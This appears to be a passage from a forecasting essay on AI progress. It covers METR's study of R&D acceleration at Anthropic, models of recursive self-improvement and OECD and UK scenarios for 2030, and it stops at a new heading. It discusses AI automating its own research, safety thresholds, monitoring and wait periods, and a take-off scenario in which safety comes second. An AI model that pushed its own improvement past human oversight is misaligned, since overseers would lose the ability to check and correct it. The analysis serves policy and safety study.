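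Todd describes the AI 2027 scenario as a modal forecast, meaning the most likely course of events. It was not its authors' median forecast when they published it, although Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The most likely date usually comes before the median, because progress can be delayed by decades but can arrive only so early. A modal forecast will therefore prove too early more often than too late.

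Forecasters at FutureSearch, a company that studied the scenario's models before publication, expected superhuman coding to take longer than the scenario predicted because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards that view during 2025, then back towards their original one early in 2026.

Then, in November, the group concluded that its forecast had been too slow. It accepted an estimate, based on METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues report that in August, even under their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. On this measure, AI progress was five months ahead of a scenario that it had trailed three months earlier. Unlike a test score, though, the 1.7 figure is an uncertain estimate, so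 a later revision could make the August forecast look better.

Company leaders have more often predicted progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three of their predictions for 2025 as misses: Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce. Only one of the five forecasts the site has settled came true. The site names no author and deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so this 20% success rate is not a fair estimate of anyone's accuracy. Todd finds the leaders only slightly too optimistic. He says a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

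The ledger's fourth miss dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his two reasons for the error. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his picture of the job on one former student who interpreted scans all day and never spoke to patients. American regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, so Hinton misjudged the job more than the technology.

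The Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" has also moved later. This may be weak evidence about capability, because a single system has to pass every test, including one on an old video game, and developers gain almost nothing by trying.

It is too early to judge most predictions of imminent AGI, though Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that they were far off the mark. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as wrong. Marcus also wrongly dismissed a forecast as "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics that followed.

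### Why forecasters were too slow on tests

One of the two reasons Todd gives for his errors is that he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one that had begun in 2024, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. The error from this compromise grows with time. Suppose the time horizon used to double every seven and a half months and now doubles every four. Over 18 months, it grows about 5-fold on the old trend and 23-fold on the new one. A forecaster who averages the two growth rates will predict an 11-fold rise, about half the actual rise if the new trend holds.

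The compromise was sensible when little more than a year of data supported the new trend, but it became harder to defend as more models fit the faster trend. Todd says he had corrected for it by the end of 2025.

His other mistake was to assume that test scores rise in equal steps. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, a given gain in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. An improvement that raises a model's score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to 18%, or a score of 40% to 58%. Someone who expects a score to keep rising by two points will badly underestimate progress once the score reaches the steep part of the curve.

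Forecasters have done better on the whole economy, where neither mistake affects their forecasts. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, not far below the actual 5.7%. Hanania concludes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapidly improving AI were clearly correct, which makes the absence of disruption more puzzling.

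Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" shows the same pattern on a small scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy but lists some misses. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not happen. The AI Digest respondents similarly overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

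Forecasters deserve only modest credit for their success on GDP and jobs, however. Large economies rarely change much in 18 months, so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have made the same prediction. AI companies' revenue was harder to predict because they were growing so quickly, and forecasters underestimated it by nearly half in 2025.

Very few of these forecasters doubted that the best AI systems would keep improving. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was above the score at the time on all five tests. Even the researchers who gave 2054 for a major mathematical proof expected AI to produce one. Hardly anyone predicted a stall and none occurred, so the record contains little evidence about how well people predict stalls.

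### How far to correct today's forecasts

There is a good case for moving forecasts earlier when they concern test scores in the next year or two and still give much weight to the trend before 2024. Extending the recent trend on the right scale is a better starting point than intuition. The case for earlier dates is weaker for more distant milestones, because most of the questions that resolve early concern tests, which capture only part of what AGI requires.

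The number of misses also exaggerates how much they teach us. If *n* errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.7, which is only an illustrative figure, ten misses count for about 1.4. Many forecasters made the same mistake about the same speed-up, so a second unexpected change in speed, in either direction, would be a more useful test than another dozen benchmarks from the same period.

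Todd was also scoring his own predictions while defending his earlier article about AGI. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of the early ones were too informal to score strictly. But he reports his failures, including the 7% for mathematics, and says that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range. The tournament and the panel support the same conclusion without relying on his choice of forecasts, though they cover some of the same progress.

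Accuracy on short-term questions may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on existential risk by 2100. That result concerns risk rather than AGI dates, but it is a reason not to assume that the forecasters who best predicted benchmark results will also be best on other questions.

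The institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, 24 years after they answered, assuming it arrives before 2100. As a rough calculation, if progress is one and a half times as fast as they expect throughout, the wait shrinks to 16 years and AGI arrives in 2042. If they underestimate the speed for only half the distance, because the rest depends on abilities that tests measure poorly, the date is 2046. If they have already corrected for their past errors, it stays at 2050. Moving the date a few years earlier seems defensible, but these errors can't justify moving it to 2028.

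Recently revised forecasts need even less correction. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in November 2026 because of METR's report. A reader who moves them earlier again because the August forecasts were too slow would be counting the same surprise twice.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and some of them concern the economy or AGI. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

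## Is AI speeding up its own development, and how far could that go?

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this helps them build the next model sooner, and that model can do more of the research, progress could keep getting faster. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. According to Diario TI, Amodei distinguishes this from AI that only assists its developers.

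Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. METR was already working inside his company to check how fast its models were improving and why.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 staff, according to extracts on thezvi.

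The main result is that Anthropic's AECI index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In other words, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the index's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, presumably because it allows for doubts about the index.

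According to the technical summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Three unreleased models had a large effect on the result. The Indian Express reports that their training runs finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. A few weeks before METR's report, the document for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. If the slope is still getting steeper, a single straight line through the whole year understates the current speed. But three models is a small sample, and the next one could lower the estimate again.

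METR says the doubling could be an overestimate or an underestimate, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text. It could be an overestimate because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be an underestimate because AECI has sometimes risen less than the models' real-world impact. METR also warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

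METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. This independence from fees makes METR more credible than a paid consultant, but it doesn't replace the missing data.

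Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

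Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. By then the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, as explained by Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

In August Anthropic said its models had not reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

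*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic then changed its position. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic had said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, it said that it had done so, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document was about a single model and the amendment was about the direction of the company's research.

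The amendment is useful evidence because Anthropic's managers can see what METR had to leave out. But it adds less than a second independent study would, because the managers and METR looked at largely the same data and the determination depends partly on models that don't exist yet.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version. So the 80% deserves less confidence than the doubling, for which METR could publish benchmark results.

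METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, which makes a doubling of the pace harder to explain. In the earlier example, compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Doubling the pace would require 225-fold growth a year (15²). If compute still grows 5-fold, efficiency has to grow 45-fold, so better methods would have to arrive about three and a half times as fast (ln 45 / ln 3).

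METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely for much the same reason. It thought other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. The numbers in the example are rough, and new training methods can bring large gains before a company has spent much compute on them. Still, either Anthropic's methods have improved at an extraordinary rate or AECI overstates the change, and both could be partly true.

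Anthropic may have sped up because it was catching up with rivals, as described earlier, rather than because of AI. If its normal pace was 20 AECI points a year and bad luck or late investment had held it to 15, its recent pace of about 29 is only 1.45 times normal. But the three unreleased models are better than any the public has seen, so Anthropic had little left to copy by the time it trained them. Catching up therefore explains the pace in late 2025 better than the pace in autumn 2026.

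Anthropic may also have increased its other inputs. Todd reports the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which would pay for more researchers, data and experiments. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

This explanation overlaps with the one METR prefers. AI agents run on chips, so a company that doubles its spending on agents is both increasing an input and using more AI. An 80% share for AI doesn't show how much came from better agents rather than more of them. The difference matters for the future because better agents can improve their successors, while running more agents costs more money.

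Anthropic could measure AI's contribution more directly by giving each new model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before other teams get it, then comparing what the two groups achieve. The comparison would be imperfect because teams share code and ideas, but it would be much better evidence than people's own estimates of how much faster they work with AI.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

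In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

Even if the answers are accurate, they can coincide with a mere doubling of the company's pace. Suppose that AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. As in the earlier example of the software engineer, the whole then becomes faster by a factor of

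1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If 55% of the work runs 12 times faster, the time needed falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or just under half, and the pace slightly more than doubles. The table gives the overall factor for other shares:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 6 times faster | 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 7.7 |

If AI can help with only 55% of the work, doing that share 12 times faster instead of 6 adds little to the overall speedup, and even instant results on that share would make the whole process no more than 2.2 times faster. Extending AI's help to 80% of the work matters far more. The share of research that AI can do is therefore a better early warning of another acceleration than its speed on the parts it already does well.

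The 55% was chosen to fit, not measured. The staff's answers may be too high, because people asked about a new model tend to think of the tasks on which it helped most. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing how badly calibrated such answers can be. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how long people had spent answering it.

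Another problem, raised in a comment on Redwood Research's site, is that AI changes what work a company does. An engineer might use an agent to build in ten minutes a chart that would have taken her two hours by hand. She is 12 times faster at making the chart, but without AI she would not have made it at all, because it wasn't worth two hours.

Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents alone have therefore at least doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

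A simple version of the argument starts with a researcher who used to spend half her time on code. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, she could at most double the number of projects she finished, and so the code she produced, even if coding took no time. Her code output therefore couldn't rise eightfold. Economists often assume instead that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If the two have equal weight, her research output is the square root of code times other work, so eight times as much code with the same amount of other work would raise it to √8 ≈ 2.8 times what it was.

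The weak point of this estimate is code quality. If AI writes longer programs, or many that people soon throw away, eight times as much code might be worth only three times as much, and the same formula would give 1.7. That is still a large improvement, but a researcher's output is only one of the things that determine a company's pace.

### When would the loop keep going?

A small model helps to separate a temporary boost from acceleration that sustains itself. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a given amount of compute can achieve, and let *R* be research effort. Suppose that *A* grows at the rate

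growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) captures how much extra research effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another. With λ = 0.6, twice the effort gives about 1.5 times the speed. The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate to 76% of its previous value if research effort stays the same.

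Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* gives a growth rate proportional to

*A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, better software speeds up its own improvement by more than the rising difficulty slows it down. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The next table keeps λ at 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

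| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 21 months | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings make *A* about a thousand times larger. This takes less than three years with β at 0.4 and more than ten with β at 0.8, although AI does all the research in both cases. Full automation of research is therefore not enough for an explosion. With β at 0.4, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in just under four years, which is impossible, so some limit outside the model would take effect first.

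Evidence about the past can help to estimate the two exponents. If *A* has been growing at a steady rate, then rising research effort must have just offset rising difficulty, which means that

λ/β = ln(yearly growth factor of *A*) / ln(yearly growth factor of *R*)

If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, the ratio is 1.6 and the loop would accelerate. If effort quadruples instead, the ratio is 0.8 and the loop would slow down. Whether software has improved faster than research effort has grown depends on what counts as effort, because the number of researchers has probably grown much more slowly than the compute they use for experiments.

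METR's finding doesn't show whether λ is larger than β. While AI is taking over more of the research, *R* rises and progress speeds up whatever the value of β. A company could double its pace this way, then slow down once there was little left to automate. To find out whether λ is larger, researchers would have to check whether progress keeps speeding up after the share of automated work levels off.

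The model also qualifies Rodriguez's point about hiring. Suppose a company whose efficiency normally triples each year doubles its research effort once, on top of its usual growth. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, its pace jumps to 1.5 times normal, then falls to 1.3 times after a year and 1.2 times after two. Because the boost fades slowly, a year of fast progress doesn't rule out a one-off cause. The estimates of Anthropic's speed have risen over that year instead of falling, which is stronger evidence against a one-off cause, though they come from a handful of models.

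### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to train trial versions of a model to see what improves it. This takes compute, so an AI that writes code instantly may still have to wait a week for its results. In a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether feedback from AI research could sustain itself.

The condition for acceleration is stricter if research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose research effort is *R* = *L*^a × *C*^(1−a), where *L* is labour and *C* is compute for experiments. If AI supplies the labour but the stock of chips is fixed, only *L* rises with *A*, and the growth rate scales as *A*^(aλ − β). With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and equal weights on labour and compute (a = 0.5), the exponent is −0.1, compared with 0.2 when labour is the only input. Each doubling of *A* then takes 1.07 times as long as the last, instead of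 0.87 times. With these values of λ and β, growth accelerates only if labour has a weight of more than two-thirds.

A good reply is that better software also lets experiments use fewer chips, since a more efficient method can train the same trial model with less computing power. If the number of useful experiments a fixed stock of chips can run also rises in proportion to *A*, the exponent goes back to 0.2. Better AI may also waste fewer experiments by choosing them more wisely. But some methods only show their value in models close to the frontier in size, and testing those methods takes more computing power as frontier models grow. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and for these exponents that range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

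METR's finding that no serious bottleneck was in sight for the next twelve months also covered compute for experiments, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Outsiders therefore can't use the report to estimate how strongly progress depends on compute, which may be the most important unknown in the argument.

The loop also works through revenue, though more slowly. Better models earn more money, which companies can spend on chips. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading companies (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he could measure. If that continued, *C* would rise too, and the loop would depend less on labour. But companies can spend money faster than suppliers can build chip factories and power stations, so this route can't speed up from month to month as software might.

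Deliberate waiting periods would slow AI development proportionally more when each generation takes less time. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before a new model works on its successors, which would add about 8% to a six-month generation but nearly half to a one-month generation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still finds the wait hopelessly short. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous levels, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's own measures first steps and includes preventing full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation.

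### The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

Within five days of METR's report, the AI Futures Project responded with new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that all the group's forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

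They first combined METR's two guesses into one number. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast gives a factor of 1.2 to 2.4.

The group emphasises that a 1.7-fold rise in the pace of progress is a much bigger change than a 1.7-fold rise in staff productivity. This is because, in the feedback model with λ = 0.6, research effort must rise 2.4 times for software progress to speed up 1.7 times. For overall progress to speed up that much, effort must rise even more if part of the progress comes from compute that is growing no faster than before.

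The group then used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
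| Tom Davidson's toy model | 2027 |
| The group's own model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at deciding which experiments are worth running. The straight-line method assumes that automation brings no further acceleration, yet it still gives a date in 2027. The group's early date therefore depends at least as much on how close the group thinks today's systems already are to the best human researchers as on a runaway loop. A benchmark index is little help in judging how close they are.

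Davidson's model depends more directly on the loop. It predicts superintelligence in about a year by assuming a "software-only singularity", in which software improvements on existing chips are enough to keep progress accelerating. That assumption is the main point in dispute, so his date can't count as evidence for it.

The methods also share much of their evidence. They draw on different combinations of METR's report, Anthropic's data and the staff surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be. The second method and one version of the fourth, for example, both use what Anthropic's staff say about how much AI helps them. If the staff overstate this, the second method gives too early a date. The group says that self-reports may be too optimistic, but it also thinks the steady exponential in the second method may be too conservative.

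### A model that failed

The February 2027 date comes from the model that, in August, put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up below 4%. The group acknowledges the failure and considered changes to the model's parameters and structure, but could not reach strong conclusions about the cause.

To get a new date, the group used the old model but kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7. In these remaining futures, AI tends to have unusually good research taste already, typically equal to a median researcher's by September 2026, so the SAR follows quickly. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this implied slower growth since the spring than in most of the remaining futures.

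Filtering treats the 1.7 as a fact, although METR's estimate is very uncertain. Suppose a forecaster gives a speed-up this large a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, she should then believe in the speed-up with a probability of

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

She should become five times as confident as before but still think the estimate is probably too high. If she started at 20%, she would end up at 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on whether a forecaster blames the old model or the new measurement.

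The AI Futures Project mostly blames the model. It has some reason to, because Anthropic's own estimates had been rising before METR reported and the simpler methods don't need the filter. But a model that has failed in a way its makers can't explain is unreliable for predicting what happens next, so February 2027 deserves the least weight of the dates in the table.

### Those who expect less

Before the report, many well-informed people expected a much smaller speed-up from AI. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, recalls that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. These forecasts now look too low for the speed-up at Anthropic, although METR would still not be surprised by a figure of 1.3.

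Earlier in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable part of companies' compute and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's study found no such slowdown at Anthropic by October, but the prediction extends through 2027. Ord expects a similar slowdown from 2027.

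OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, which is also later than the AI Futures Project's date. A company's target is not a forecast, and OpenAI may have a less demanding system in mind than the SAR. But OpenAI can see its own unreleased models and has still set a later date for what may be an easier milestone.

People who expect less acceleration can accept that Anthropic's AECI scores rose twice as fast and still doubt the rest of the argument. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that success on real research tasks has been growing more slowly than benchmark scores. If AI's ability to choose good research directions improves even more slowly, AI could do nearly all the coding while people still make the decisions that determine how fast research moves. In the 12-times example, the share would then stay near 55% and the overall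 speed-up would never pass 2.2 times, however good the coding became.

On the other side, Mowshowitz thinks that extending the current trend puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's automation figures, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Such projections depend on the last parts of research being about as easy to automate as the first, and the staff interviews give only limited support for that. Staff told METR that AI still speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

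A 2027 date therefore seems possible, but it would require more than what METR measured. Within about a year, AI would have to learn to choose experiments as well as the best researchers do, and outsiders can't check how well it chooses them now. Anthropic could make the forecast much easier to judge by publishing, for each new model, how often its researchers follow the model's choice of experiment over their own and how those experiments turn out.

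## How should one reason about several possible speeds over ten years?

Even if the doubling time is steady, a small error in estimating it leads to a very large error in a ten-year forecast. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years and about 145,000-fold in ten. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years and about a billion-fold in ten. Forecasts based on these two doubling times differ by a factor of about six for 2028 and more than 7,000 for 2036. An error in the starting level matters far less, because it shifts the date at which each later level is reached by the same amount.

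The measure also loses its meaning when extrapolated over ten years. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. By 2036, that would grow to about 870 years of full-time work if it doubled every seven months, or about 6 million years if it doubled every four. Nobody can time a person on tasks that long. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at tasks that take a month, because they think the time horizon is no longer a useful indicator after that.

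They also show how much depends on whether the doubling time itself changes. They start from a doubling time of seven months for software tasks and ask when AI would match or surpass people on most or all cognitive abilities:

| Each doubling compared with the last | Date |
|---|---|
| 30% faster | 2027 |
| 10% faster | 2030 |
| 3% faster | 2034 |
| The same | 2037 |

These dates are consistent with needing about 20 doublings from summer 2025. If each doubling took 30% longer than the last, 20 of them would take nearly 370 years. None of these dates is very reliable, since 20 doublings go far past the one-month limit. But a forecaster who can't tell whether doublings are getting slightly shorter or longer has very little idea of the date.

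### Four futures from the OECD

Another approach is to describe several possible futures and ask what each would require. Hobbs and colleagues described four for 2030, based on published research, interviews with nine specialists in computing and robotics, and extrapolated benchmark trends. They used information up to October 2025, and an OECD expert group reviewed the results.

| Future | What AI can do in 2030 | What would bring it about | Software tasks at 50% success |
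|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Short, clearly defined tasks, with a lot of human help | Scaling stops paying off and no major new method appears, or investment collapses | 4 hours |
| Slows | An assistant's work of hours or days, with people checking important decisions | The easy discoveries run out, and costs and shortages limit scaling | 2 days |
| Continues | Digital projects of about a month, under general direction | Scaling and new methods keep delivering as before | 24 days |
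| Accelerates | Most or all cognitive work at human level or better | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI's help with AI research combine | More than a month |

These are 24-hour days, so 24 of them are 576 hours, or more than 14 ordinary working weeks.

Hobbs and colleagues score each future on nine abilities, from language to robotics, with 5 as human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the accelerating future, AI reaches 5 on seven abilities but only 4 on the two that involve physical work. They also describe variants in which abilities advance unevenly, such as an AI that reasons and plans well but can't retain anything new it learns on the job.

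Each future has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, but then their speed levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. These parallels show that technologies can follow any of these paths, but they don't help predict which one AI will follow.

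Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their futures, which is understandable when experts have so little confidence in their own predictions. The specialists they interviewed mostly expected something like the slowing or continuing future, though all of them thought a wide range was plausible. A government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each future, and that decision implicitly gives each one a weight.

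The International AI Safety Report 2026 adopted the same four futures, according to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. In the report's version, AI systems become expert collaborators if progress continues, and match or surpass people at remote work if it accelerates. This agreement adds little independent support, because Hobbs and colleagues received input from the report's writing team and interviewed its chair, Yoshua Bengio, as one of their nine specialists.

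### Five futures from the British government

In the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the speed of progress is only part of one of six uncertainties. The other five are who controls the leading models, how secure they are, how widely people use them, how many jobs they replace and how far countries cooperate.

The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They began with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations (2⁵). The office's analysts removed the combinations that made no sense, and the experts voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote all the scenarios and made job losses a separate uncertainty. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5:

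| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job losses | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shortages of compute and data, and the limits of current designs, slow progress after 2028 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Conflict disrupts chip supplies, and open-weight models nearly catch up with the best |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Progress continues, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms |
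| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Progress continues, but AI replaces many workers and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | AI automates AI research and outperforms experts from 2029, while safety comes second |

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, but unemployment is stable in the first and at recession levels in the second. A labour ministry that knew exactly how fast AI would improve still wouldn't know which of the two to prepare for.

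The office also declines to estimate likelihoods, but it leaves out a stall, which implies a judgement about how likely one is. Even at its lowest capability score, systems are substantially better than those of 2026. Leaving out a stall is reasonable given how regularly the frontier has risen, but an official who wants to test a plan against one has to use a scenario from the OECD or from CFG, whose five scenarios include a new AI winter. The British and OECD scenarios also draw on some of the same thinking, since the office lists Hobbs among the outside experts who advised it or reviewed its work.

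### What 2026 has already overtaken

The OECD's numbers for software went out of date very quickly. In its scenario where progress stalls, the time horizon levels off at about four hours, twice GPT-5's. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. In the scenario where progress slows, the horizon reaches two days by mid-2030. GPT-6 Astra was close to that in September 2026, if the third-hand figure of about 40 hours is right.

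Even the OECD's fastest curve appears to have been too slow. In that curve, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one is 10% faster. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it would reach 40 hours in about September 2027, a year after GPT-6 Astra apparently did. Some of that gap comes from METR's change of tasks, which also raised GPT-5's score. Starting the curve from the higher score cuts the gap to about nine months.

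Progress in mathematics has also been faster than the slower scenarios allowed. In both British scenarios where progress slows, AI still struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the proofs of autumn 2026, even allowing for human help. In the Take-Off scenario, the dramatic effects begin in 2029, yet AI already seems to be speeding up its own development at Anthropic. That is one company, though, and nobody has shown an AI system that outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task.

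Predictions about robots, learning on the job and mass unemployment remain open, as does the possibility of a stall. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau at a higher level than the one they described. It makes sense to respond to the events of 2026 by replacing the numbers while keeping the four shapes.

### Putting weights on the futures

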